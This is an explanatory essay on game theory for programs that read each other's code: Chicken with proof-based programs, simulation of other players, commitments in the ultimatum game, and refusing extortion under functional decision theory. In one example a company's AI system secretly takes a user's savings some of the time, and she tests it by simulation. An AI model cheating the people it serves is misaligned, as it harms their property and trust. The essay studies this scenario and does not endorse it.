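1. The weaker program dares only if it proves that the stronger one swerves, which means proving that the stronger one's search fails. A search can fail only in a consistent system, because an inconsistent system proves everything. So the weaker program would have to prove that the stronger system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. The weaker program therefore swerves.
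2. The stronger program can follow this reasoning, because it has the consistency of the weaker system as an axiom. It proves that the weaker program swerves, and it dares.

### The pairing that depends on proof limits

DUPOC always dares against the yielder. DUPOC swerves only if it proves that the yielder swerves, and the yielder swerves only if it proves that DUPOC dares. So if DUPOC swerved, the yielder would have proved the false statement that DUPOC dares.

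The yielder swerves only if it can prove within its own limit that DUPOC dares. If that limit is large enough for the yielder to write out DUPOC's entire search, it can show that the search fails, so it swerves and gets 1. If DUPOC's limit is instead larger than the yielder's by a sufficient factor, the two programs crash. To see why, suppose the yielder found a proof that DUPOC dares. DUPOC could check that proof, conclude that the yielder swerves, and swerve itself. Its conclusion would then be false, so the yielder can't find such a proof. Between these cases, the outcome depends on the details of the proof system.

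Critch and colleagues leave three pairings of this sort open in the prisoner's dilemma. In one, DUPOC meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it proves that the other side will defect. They conjecture that DUPOC defects and the mirror image cooperates. Proving this would require showing that one program's search runs out and that the other program can't prove that it does. If proofs can have any length, an algorithm by Barasz and colleagues can calculate the outcome of many such pairings, but Critch and colleagues say it is unclear whether all those programs have versions that work when proof length is limited.

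### A less destructive fallback

Barasz and colleagues listed games other than the prisoner's dilemma as an open problem. Their paper noted that programs like FairBot turn any finite game they play with each other into a coordination or bargaining problem, but the paper did not show how to resolve it.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends proof-based programs to arbitrary games. It first shows that these programs need to be able to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of deterministic proof-based programs, some other program beats them all, so the game has no equilibrium even if the owners choose their programs at random. The game does have an equilibrium if the programs themselves can randomise.

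The post then gives a method for improving on an ordinary equilibrium. Each program plays its part in a better outcome if it proves that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. Löb's theorem ensures that these programs reach the better outcome.

In Chicken, this method can produce a milder version of DUPOC, with mutual swerving as the better outcome and the randomised equilibrium as the fallback. The program swerves if it proves that the other program swerves, and otherwise dares with probability 1/6. The next table shows what happens when each version plays against "always dare".

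| | Chance of a crash | "Always dare" gets | The other program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | certain | −9 | −9 |
| Milder version | 1/6 | 2⅔ | −⅔ |

The milder version still removes the incentive to dare, because daring against it earns 2⅔, less than the 3 from mutual swerving. If an opponent dares anyway, the milder version's owner loses much less than DUPOC's owner would.

The choice of fallback still favours one outcome over others. If the owners start from the equilibrium with payoffs of 5 and 1, the method changes nothing, because that outcome is already efficient. One commenter on the post considered proof-based programs "increasingly deprecated" as a way to study decisions, and preferred algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

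### When simulating the other player helps or hurts

A player who can't prove what the other side will do may be able to simulate it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's exact action, and then makes the best reply. The simulated player either doesn't know whether it has been simulated or can't react to it.

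If a subsidy more than covers the cost of simulating, the simulator always simulates, and the other player becomes a Stackelberg leader. In Chicken, this removes the equilibrium in which the simulator dares and the one in which both drivers randomise. In the remaining equilibrium, the other driver dares and the simulator swerves, for a payoff of 1.

Whether the subsidy hurts the simulator depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Kovařík and colleagues note that the simulator can benefit in games where the randomised equilibrium is worse for both players than either lopsided one. With the payoffs used here, the simulator can't benefit, because its lowest payoff in any of the three equilibria is 1.

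The equilibrium in which the simulator dares remains whether or not simulating reduces the simulator's payoff. A driver who is certain that the other will swerve learns nothing from a simulation and can dare without running one.

A little doubt can make simulating worthwhile. If the other driver dares with probability p, simulating avoids an expected loss of 10p, so it beats daring blindly whenever it takes less than 10p off the driver's payoff. If it takes off 0.5, any probability above 5% is enough. If it takes off nothing, any doubt at all is enough. But if the other driver is sure that the simulator will simulate them, they can dare and get the 5. The ability to simulate therefore hurts a driver who can't convince the other driver that they won't use it.

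Kovařík and colleagues give a smaller example of the same effect, in which the simulator chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so the ordinary equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player always simulates, the column player can choose Right. The row player's best reply is then Up, which gives the row player 1 and the column player 2. The row player is therefore worse off by 1 for having the information, even though nothing is deducted from its payoff for simulating.

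Simulation can help both players when the only obstacle is that one can't trust the other. In the main example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can let a company's AI system manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could instead have it take everything. Without simulation, Alice expects this and refuses.

If Alice can test the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice tests the system five times in six and trusts it without testing the rest of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Over a wide range of costs, making the test cheaper makes the company cheat less but doesn't make Alice test more often, because the cheating rate has to leave her indifferent between testing and trusting.

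Kovařík and colleagues prove a result about games in which the simulator does better than in any ordinary equilibrium when the simulated player moves first and picks its own best outcome. In such a game, some equilibrium is better for both players than every ordinary one, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by little enough and that the other player is indifferent among the simulator's best replies whenever there is more than one. Chicken is not such a game, because a simulated player who moves first will dare, which leaves the simulator with a payoff of 1.

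In other games, simulation helps only the simulator or harms everyone. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the simulator never does worse than in the ordinary equilibrium. Now suppose two people could run a profitable business together, but one of them protects the proceeds with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money. The person choosing the password expects this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profit. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to tell whether simulation can improve on every ordinary equilibrium for both players.

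These results assume that the simulator always plays its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a simulator defects whatever it learns, so simulation doesn't produce cooperation. FairBot and DUPOC produce it because they sometimes pass up the best reply.

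## The ultimatum game: the side that answers can make the demand

In Chicken, either driver can make the demand, because both have the same actions. In the ultimatum game, the proposer names a split of 12 units, and the responder can only accept or reject it. The proposer gets nearly all of the units in the standard analysis. When programs can read each other's code, the responder can get nearly all of them instead.

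### Why a threat to reject fails in the ordinary game

Suppose the responder announces that they will reject any offer below 6, and the proposer offers 1 anyway. The responder still does best by accepting. The proposer can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

The responder's plan is still part of a Nash equilibrium. If the proposer offers 6 and the responder would reject anything lower, neither gains by changing plans alone. Game theorists rule this equilibrium out with a stricter requirement called subgame perfection. Each player's plan must be a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if both players follow their plans. Rejecting an offer of 1 is not a best reply once the proposer has made it, so the responder's plan fails.

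In a program game, the responder's owner has no decision left to make once the offer arrives, so the threat to reject a low offer is credible. The proposer's program must also be able to read the responder's rule. A hidden program would bind its owner just as firmly, but the proposer would have no reason to offer more.

### The reversal

A responder program can set the split of 12 units by accepting offers of 11 or more and rejecting everything else. A proposer program that reads this code and makes the best reply offers 11, because it can keep at most 1 unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) describes a responder that sets the split of $10 in the same way. It looks for a policy that earns $10, finds none, and then looks for one that earns $9. Rejecting every offer below $9 earns that amount if the proposer calculates the best offer.

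The proposer's owner can also make a demand by submitting a program that offers 1 whatever code it reads. A responder program that makes the best reply accepts the 1. If this proposer program meets the responder program that rejects anything below 11, both owners get 0.

The table adds a more careful demand program, the tester. It first runs the proposer's program against a responder that accepts only 11 or more. If the proposer's program offers 11 in that test, the tester also accepts only 11 or more. Otherwise it accepts any positive offer. Each cell lists the proposer's payoff first.

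| | Accepts only 11 or more | Accepts any positive offer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers 1 | 0, 0 | 11, 1 | 11, 1 |
| Makes the best offer | 1, 11 | 11, 1 | 1, 11 |

Without the tester, a proposer has no reason to be stubborn. The flexible program gets 11 from a responder that accepts anything, as the stubborn one does, and it gets 1 instead of 0 from a responder that insists on 11. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) argue in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that human proposers likewise do at least as well by waiting to see the responder's demand and matching it. But the tester gives way to a stubborn proposer and makes its demand only of a flexible one, so being stubborn against it earns the proposer 11 instead of 1.

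### What people do with this power

Chlaß and Miettinen also ran an experiment with 288 students in Jena, who split 12 euros in each of 16 rounds and met a new partner every time. If bargaining failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. The students played one of three versions:

- The responder set a minimum acceptable offer, but the proposer couldn't see it. This is the ordinary ultimatum game.
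- The proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer.
- Both players set binding minimums at the same time, and both then saw them.

If everyone cared only about money, a responder with a visible minimum would demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 they would get anyway. No responder did this, and their visible minimums averaged about 6.4 euros. By the last round, these minimums were still about 2.4 to 2.7 euros higher than the hidden ones in the ordinary game, and the responders earned over 2 euros more.

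The theory predicted that proposers would hold back when both players could commit, but nearly all players on both sides ended up demanding 5 or 6 euros. By the last round, players reached agreement more often in both versions with visible commitments than in the ordinary game, by 21 and 26 percentage points.

Visible commitments therefore moved money in the predicted direction, but people stopped near the equal split. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, which a program has only if its owner programs them in. People may also be reluctant to bind themselves. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, responders chose how much they would lose by backing down from their minimum. Fewer than 40% chose a loss large enough to make their minimum fully credible, although proposers offered more to those who did.

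### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Two owners can end up with nothing even if neither is greedy. Suppose the responder's program rejects every offer below 6, and the proposer sincerely believes they deserve 7 of the 12 units, so they offer 5. If neither gives way, the deal fails. The deal would go through if the responder's program accepted 5, but then every proposer who read its code would have a reason to ask for 7.

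Yudkowsky popularised a rule between these two policies. Suppose the responder thinks it fair for the proposer to keep 6 units, and the proposer offers a split in which it keeps y. The responder always accepts if y is 6 or less, and otherwise accepts with a probability slightly below 6/y.

A proposer who asks for y earns, on average, y times the probability of acceptance. For any y above 6, that probability is slightly less than 6/y, so the average payoff is slightly less than 6. Asking for exactly 6 earns 6 for certain, and asking for less earns less. No proposer can therefore raise their average payoff by asking for more than 6, whatever they believe about fairness.

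If the probability were exactly 6/y, the proposer would get 6 on average from any demand, fair or greedy, and would have no reason to prefer the fair one. Yudkowsky makes the fair demand strictly better by raising the fraction to the power 1.01. For the 12-unit game, this gives the following results.

| Split (proposer : responder) | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
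|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 : 5 | 86% | 5.99 | 4.28 |
| 8 : 4 | 75% | 5.98 | 2.99 |
| 9 : 3 | 66% | 5.98 | 1.99 |
| 10 : 2 | 60% | 5.97 | 1.19 |
| 11 : 1 | 54% | 5.96 | 0.54 |

A proposer who sincerely thinks 7 is fair, and insists on it, gets about 6 on average. The responder gets about 4.3, and bargaining fails about one time in seven, whereas it would fail every time under flat refusal. Under the rule, the responder gets about 0.7 units less than by accepting the 5, and this loss keeps other proposers from asking for 7.

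The graded program rejects an 11:1 offer nearly half the time, so it averages 0.54 from such offers, when always accepting would earn 1. But a program that accepts everything invites an 11:1 offer from every proposer who reads its code, while the graded program gets 6 from a proposer who responds to incentives. If the other proposers all offer 1 regardless, the graded program does better on average as long as more than about 8% of proposers respond to incentives.

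One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post about the graded rule, objected that the rule can't induce a better offer than flatly refusing anything below half would. That is true if the proposer calculates correctly. The commenter also thought that the rule might encourage an over-optimistic proposer to risk a low offer. Grading helps only when the proposer makes a low offer anyway, out of conviction or by mistake.

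### Where the rule came from

Yudkowsky first proposed the principle in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 in total from mutual defection and 12 from mutual cooperation. The first player considers 12 each fair, but the second thinks a fair split would be 11 for the first player and 13 for the second. Accepting that split would reward the second player for holding that opinion. But the first player can safely accept 10 for themselves and 11 for the second player, because the second player then gets less than the 12 they would have had from mutual cooperation. Both players still do better than with mutual defection.

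The ultimatum game has no such intermediate outcome, because every accepted split adds up to 12, so if the responder gets less than 6, the proposer gets more than 6. Random rejection makes intermediate outcomes possible as average payoffs, such as 5.99 and 4.28.

The rule wastes some of the gains whenever the players disagree. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give the other side no incentive to lie about what it wants.

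In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful scheme in which each player receives what the other considers that player's fair share. If the proposer thinks a 7:5 split is fair and the responder thinks 6:6 is, the proposer gets 6 and the responder gets 5. This wastes 1 unit, compared with about 1.7 under the graded rule when the proposer always offers 5. Another commenter replied that a player in Armstrong's scheme gains nothing by treating the other well, so a trace of spite or a small error is enough to make them choose the worse outcome for the other side. Even a tiny penalty, such as the one from the power 1.01, prevents this.

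### Why the proposer needs a rule as well

Against a proposer program that always makes the best reply, the graded program would get 6, while a program that rejects anything below 11 would get 11. A responder's owner who expects such a proposer should therefore not submit the graded program. It makes sense only if proposers also refuse to reward greed.

Yudkowsky therefore gives the proposer a corresponding rule. In his 10-dollar game, a proposer facing a responder who accepts only $9 could offer $5, or could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The second policy gives the responder $4.50 on average, less than the $5 they would have got by accepting an even split. In the 12-unit game, the proposer can agree to a demand for 11 with probability slightly less than 6/11.

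The proposer has to apply this to every responder program, including ones with greedy acceptance curves. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder wouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best reply to that curve is to offer 8 of the 12 units, which the responder accepts four times in nine. The proposer then averages about 1.8 units and the responder about 3.6, so this curve is worse for the responder than a fair split, even if the proposer gives in completely.

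Another commenter pointed this out and added that someone could design a better greedy curve. Their general answer was for the proposer to choose the offer, or lottery over offers, that earns the proposer the most while keeping the greedy responder's average below the fair amount.

If both owners follow such rules and both regard 6 as fair, each gets 6. Neither can gain by switching programs, because the other's program keeps any opponent's average at or below 6.

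The two rules also work together when the owners disagree. Suppose again that the proposer considers a 7:5 split fair and the responder considers 6:6 fair. The proposer can offer 6 just under 42% of the time and 5 otherwise. The responder then averages just under the 5 that the proposer considers fair, and the proposer averages almost 6. This is nearly Armstrong's outcome, and bargaining fails only about one time in 12.

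### Responders who accept too much

The derivation assumes that the proposer knows which acceptance rule they face. If they don't, a few soft responders, whom Yudkowsky calls "doves", can make greedy offers profitable. In his example, most responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. If doves accept with probability 90%, the proposer averages $6.30 from them. The greedy offer then earns more than the fair one if more than 1 in 14 responders is a dove.

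The gentle curve in the table above is even easier to undermine. If doves accept everything, a share of less than 1 in 100 is enough to make any of the greedy splits worth trying. A steeper curve would tolerate more doves, but it would also increase the losses from honest disagreements. Programs that can read each other's code avoid the problem, because the proposer can make low offers to doves and fair offers to everyone else.

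Yudkowsky suggests that doves could explain why people punish low offers more harshly than his rule would. In the experimental results he cites, people accepted an offer of $5 out of $10 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. At those rates, a proposer would average $4.74 by offering $4, $3.15 by offering $3 and $1.80 by offering $1.

Some people in these experiments were easier to exploit. About 92% of those who did well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4, according to figures Yudkowsky read off a graph. A proposer would average $5.52 by offering them $4 and $4.95 by offering $5. If these people had submitted their acceptance rates as a program, a proposer who read it would have offered them less than half.

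### Deciding what is fair

The rule doesn't define a fair share. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" solution to that problem and covers only how to defend it. The two owners' programs would also be in equilibrium with 3:9 in place of 6:6, as the folk theorem suggests. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived his solution from basic principles of decision-making. He thinks of the fair split as a Schelling point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

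An even split may look obvious when two strangers divide money that neither has earned, but less so when one side has worked harder or needs the money more. Theorists have proposed conflicting formal definitions of a fair split. Attitudes to fairness also differed between the two groups of players compared in *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook. Almost half of the Kenyan farmers in one group rejected offers of 30%.

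The wider the gap, the more often the deal fails. If the proposer insists on 7, it fails about one time in seven, but if they sincerely insist on 9, it fails one time in three. Nobody gains by exaggerating their fair share, but owners who honestly overestimate it still lose part of the 12 units.

### When the responder doesn't know the payoffs

To calculate 6/y, the responder has to know how much the proposer would keep. Reading the proposer's program may not reveal this, because code can compute an offer without including what the deal is worth to its owner.

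Yudkowsky uses the sale of a used car to illustrate bargaining outside the laboratory. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value. Suppose the seller considers an equal split of that $3,000 fair, and the buyer offers $5,300. The buyer would gain $2,700 instead of the fair $1,500, so the seller should accept with a probability slightly below 1,500/2,700, or about 56%.

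But if the car were worth only $5,600 to the buyer, the same offer would divide the gain equally, and the seller should accept it for certain. A seller who can't tell these two buyers apart can't apply the rule correctly, and the buyer who values the car more has an incentive to pretend it is worth only $5,600 to him.

The experiment in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* varied this kind of knowledge. Buyers made take-it-or-leave-it offers to sellers for 30 rounds. In some versions, buyers knew only their own value and sellers knew only their own cost. In others, one or both sides also knew the other's. Fairness mattered less when the players had less information.

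The responder also has to know what the proposer would get if the offer were rejected. In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, the proposer kept 2 euros after a rejection. Against such a proposer, accepting an 11:1 split 54% of the time is too often, because the proposer would average about 6.9. To keep the average below 6, the responder has to accept less than four times in nine. The 2013 post gives a similar warning about trading partners who can get the same offer elsewhere.

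### Proposers who commit first

The graded rule is a commitment, and a proposer may already have made one of their own. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who responds to the published rule by saying that they locked in their offer before they knew whom they would face. Publishing the rule can no longer change that offer. If the offer is an 11:1 split, the responder gets 0.54 on average by keeping to the rule, or 1 by accepting outright.

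The argument for keeping to the rule is that an exception for locked-in offers would reward proposers for locking them in. Against a responder that makes no exception, a stubborn proposer, which always offers 1, averages 5.96, only 0.04 less than a fair proposer. But it gains 5 whenever it meets a responder that accepts any offer. An owner who has to write the proposer's program without knowing which responder it will meet therefore has good reason to make it stubborn if even a few responders accept any offer.

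Yudkowsky applies the same argument to a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. If someone designed the robot that way, he says, the proposer should offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%. He makes an exception for natural obstacles. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair", since refusing it gives nobody an incentive to behave better.

People in experiments make a similar distinction. They accept $2 out of $10 far more often when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more.

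Applying this distinction to programs requires judging why a program is stubborn, but its code may not show whether its owner wrote it to extract concessions. If other programs give way to stubbornness that looks accidental, owners will try to make their demands look accidental. Yudkowsky argues that an arrangement in which a robot gets its $9 is unstable, because other agents would turn themselves into such robots. It is still an equilibrium by Tennenholtz's definition, because the proposer can't do better against that robot than to hand over the $9.

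Outside program games, the responder also has to carry out the random choice honestly. *Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-hand account by an employee who told their boss in advance how likely they were to resign after each possible performance rating, including a 10% chance after an average one. They received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss never saw the roll, and had declined an offer to make the random draw verifiable. An employee in that position could always stay and lie about the roll, which would leave the boss with no reason to give a better rating. A program's owner can't cheat like this if the program's code fixes the odds and the computer draws the random number.

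## Extortion, and programs that refuse to pay

In the threat game, the target already has the 4 units that the threatener demands, whereas in the ultimatum game the players can get the units only by agreeing. Extortion means using a threat to obtain a payment that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had not been there. A target's owner can respond with a refusal policy, a commitment not to pay in such cases, or to pay too rarely for extortion to be worthwhile.

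### Trade, hard bargains and deterrence

A program that refuses extortion has to recognise it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that this is hard. They imagine two agents who receive $100 if they agree on how to split it. An agent who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer. But an agent who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 latte unless the customer pays for it.

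One way to tell such cases apart is to ask what the target would have had if the other side had not been there.

| Demand | If the target complies | If the other side were absent | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.95 for a latte | a latte worth more to it than $3.95 | no latte | Trade |
| $80 out of $100 | $20 | nothing | Hard bargain |
| "Don't invade us, or we will strike back" | no conquest | nobody to conquer | Deterrence |
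| 4 units, or the threatener does harm | −4 | 0 | Extortion |

A hard bargainer takes most of the gain but still leaves the other side better off than it would be alone. In deterrence, the threatener demands only that the target not harm it, so the target is no worse off than if the threatener didn't exist.

*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares extortion ("give me something or I'll hurt you") with brinksmanship ("offer me something or I'll blow up our deal"). The two threats sound nearly the same, and carrying out either may also hurt the one making it. According to the post, they differ in the default point, the outcome from which each side measures its gains and losses.

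### Disputes about the baseline

We can't tell from the payoffs which default point to use. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. If the default is that the target refuses and the threatener does harm, the threatener gets −1 and the target gets −10. Payment changes these payoffs to 4 and −4, so the threatener gains 5, the target gains 6, and the payment looks like an ordinary purchase of safety. It looks like extortion only if the default is 0 for both.

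Using the other side's absence as the baseline can also mislead. Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and offers to stop for $10. Anyone who pays is worse off than if the neighbour had never moved in, because the evening would then have been quiet for free. But if the neighbour plays the music because they love it, most people would call the offer a trade. The same offer is extortion if the neighbour dislikes the music and plays it to get people to pay for silence.

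The more useful baseline for a program deciding whether to refuse is what the other side would do if it knew it would never be paid. The music lover would carry on, so refusing to pay only means more noise, but the other neighbour would stop. A lender would still repossess a house, because doing so recovers money. In the threat game, a threatener who expected no payment would leave the target alone, because it loses 1 unit by doing harm.

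Another test, whether the target would do better if everyone knew that it refused such demands, is too broad. In the ultimatum game, a responder known to refuse anything below 11 gets 11 from a proposer that maximizes its own payoff, so the test would count even an equal split as extortion.

A program that defines threats too narrowly will pay threateners who present their demands as sales, while one that defines them too broadly will turn down good trades. Miller and colleagues describe an AI system that refuses all blackmail but still wants to be able to bribe some of its enemies into becoming allies. Whether an offer counts as a threat also depends on what the other side wants, which may not be clear from its code.

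The two owners may also use different baselines. Suppose the threatener's owner sincerely believes that the target owes that owner 4 units. By that baseline, the demand only collects a debt, and refusing to pay is theft. If each owner submits a program that never gives in to what the owner regards as theft, the target refuses, the threatener carries out its threat, and the payoffs are −1 and −10.

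### The threat game as a choice of programs

Suppose the threatener's owner in the threat game can submit either a committed program, which harms any target that doesn't pay, or a harmless program. The target's owner can submit either a payer, which pays if refusing would bring harm, or a refuser, which never pays.

| | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 4, −4 | −1, −10 |
| Harmless | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

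The stable pairs are the two equilibria described earlier: the committed program with the payer, and the harmless program with the refuser.

The contest therefore resembles Chicken. Each owner can submit a firm program or a yielding one, and prefers the stable pair in which their own program is firm. If both submit firm programs, both get their worst payoff.

This game differs from Chicken in a way that hurts the target. A driver in Chicken gains 2 by daring against someone who swerves, but the refuser does no better than the payer against a harmless program, and 6 worse against a committed one. If the threatener's owner will submit one of these two programs regardless of what the target's owner does, the payer never does worse than the refuser, and it is the better choice if there is any chance of meeting a committed program.

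Refusal becomes valuable when the threatener's behaviour depends on the target's program. A selective threatener, which works like the tester in the ultimatum game, threatens payers and leaves refusers alone, so a payer gets −4 and a refuser gets 0. This also works well for the threatener's owner, because the program gets 4 from payers, as the committed program does, and avoids the 1 that the committed program loses against refusers.

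### When refusal deters, and when it is worth its cost

A threatener who can't read the target's program has to estimate the probability p that the target will pay. The threatener gains 4 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 5p − 1, so threatening is profitable only if p is above 1/5. More generally, if the threatener gains g when a threat succeeds and loses c when carrying one out, p must be above c/(g + c).

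The target can therefore deter a calculating threatener by paying with a probability just under one in five, much as the graded rule in the ultimatum game lets a responder accept some unfair offers. If a threat arrives anyway, the target loses about 8.8 on average under this policy, compared with 10 if it always refuses. But the right probability depends on g and c, and an owner who knows neither can be sure of staying below the threshold only by having the program always refuse.

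The less the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, the more often the target must refuse in order to deter it. If the threatener lost 0.1 instead of 1, the target would have to refuse more than about 97.5% of the time. If the threatener lost nothing, even a target that always refused would give it no reason to stop.

The target loses 4 each time it pays and 10 each time a threat is carried out. Always refusing is therefore better for it than always paying only if the threats carried out when it refuses number fewer than 0.4 times the threats it would face if it paid. Suppose it would face 100 threats if it always paid, for a total loss of 400. With constant refusal, it loses 300 if threateners still carry out 30 threats, 400 if they carry out 40, and 500 if they carry out 50.

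*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three conditions under which extortion tends to work. The threatener must have much more to gain than it risks, the target must have much less to gain than to lose by refusing, and carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than it hurts the threatener. In the threat game, the threatener risks 1 to gain 4. By refusing, the target saves 4 if the threatener backs down, but loses 6 more than it would by paying if the threatener carries out the threat. Doing so hurts the target ten times as much as it hurts the threatener.

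### Refusing after the threat has arrived

A program's owner chooses a refusal policy before any threat arrives. Refusing is harder to justify for an agent that has made no commitment and already faces a threat. Causal decision theory, the most popular formal theory of rational choice, evaluates each action by what it would cause from that moment on. Paying would cause a loss of 4 and refusing a loss of 10, so the theory recommends paying.

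Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for refusing to pay in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their main example, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. She predicts perfectly, and the agent has just received her blackmail letter.

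An agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. The agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse.

Under functional decision theory, the agent instead chooses the output of its decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including the blackmailer's prediction. If the output is to pay, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is to refuse, she never runs the program or sends the letter, and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in hand.

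*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reaches the same answer through policy selection. The agent chooses the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe, as if it had not yet observed anything, and then follows that rule. Policy selection is one of the two ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009. Causal decision theory would also recommend committing to such a rule if the agent could do so early enough. An agent that expects a blackmailer to steal its source code will pay for the chance to commit to refusing before the theft.

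None of this makes refusal unconditional. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while paying always costs $1,000, so *Functional Decision Theory* still recommends refusing. Above an error rate of 0.1%, it recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent should pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.)

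This is the same break-even calculation as in the threat game. There, the target can tolerate errors of up to 40% because the harm is only two and a half times the demand, whereas in the blackmail example it is a thousand times the demand. Refusal is therefore much harder to justify when a small demand comes with a threat of enormous harm, unless the threatener predicts the target's behaviour almost perfectly.

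### Whether it is rational to refuse

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying $1, once, to a highly reliable but fallible blackmailer, and who will never be in a similar situation again. He argues that refusing to pay would be insane. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably never have received the threat. Schwarz replies, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

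If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay the $1 only when the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. The two sides disagree only about blackmailers that reliable, because for all others functional decision theory also recommends paying.

Schwarz also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how to measure success. Agents who pay do much better among those already facing the blackmailer, but refusers do better when the comparison includes the many agents whom the blackmailer leaves alone. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime should care about the wider comparison, but points out that its result depends on the environment, because someone might set out to punish agents that use functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in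 which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves and not on the theory behind its behaviour. They haven't found a satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

Their theory also needs a list of what depends on the agent's decision procedure, and they call working this out perhaps the theory's largest open problem. A threatener's behavior clearly depends on the target's decision procedure if the threatener runs the target's program, but this is much less clear if the threatener has only met similar targets.

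Program games avoid much of this dispute. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that AI systems don't need an unusual decision theory to benefit from reading each other's code. An owner who follows causal decision theory can see that submitting a program that refuses to pay will cause a selective threatener to do no harm, so they have an ordinary reason to submit one.

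### Threateners that refusal does not deter

These arguments for refusal assume that the threatener responds to the target's policy. Some harmful programs don't, whether because their owners made a mistake or because they make the same threat to every program they meet. A refuser gets −10 from each of them. By the break-even calculation, refusal is still the better policy if such programs make fewer than 40% of the threats a payer would face, provided that the refuser deters all the others.

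A program that pays only the threateners that would do harm regardless has the same drawback as one that makes an exception for locked-in offers in the ultimatum game. It would get 0 and the committed threatener would get 4, so owners would submit committed threateners.

Defenders of refusal answer with Yudkowsky's distinction between natural obstacles and stubbornness designed to extract concessions. By that distinction, a target should also refuse when an owner sends out a program with no authority to negotiate, since the owner still collects the money. But the target's only evidence may be the program's code.

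An unresponsive threatener profits only if enough targets pay. Suppose it meets 100 targets, gaining 4 from each one that pays and losing 1 on each one that refuses. If 25 pay, it gains 100 and loses 75, for a profit of 25. If only 15 pay, it gains 60 and loses 85, for a net loss of 25. An owner who can foresee this loss won't submit the program, even though the program itself never responds to anything.

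In that situation, refusal protects targets as a group more than it protects the one that refuses. When 25 of the 100 targets are payers, at least 5 of them must start refusing before the threatener stops making a profit. A payer that switches alone loses 10 instead of 4 and leaves the threat in place. Once enough have switched, the remaining payers are safe too, without having taken the risk of the larger loss.

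Targets might solve this problem by committing together or by following a public rule. *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* observes that a general policy of not negotiating with terrorists seems to have served governments well, and argues that the result depends on how many other potential extorters and targets there are. An audience can also help the threatener, who loses 1 by carrying out a threat in public but gains 4 if doing so persuades another target to pay.

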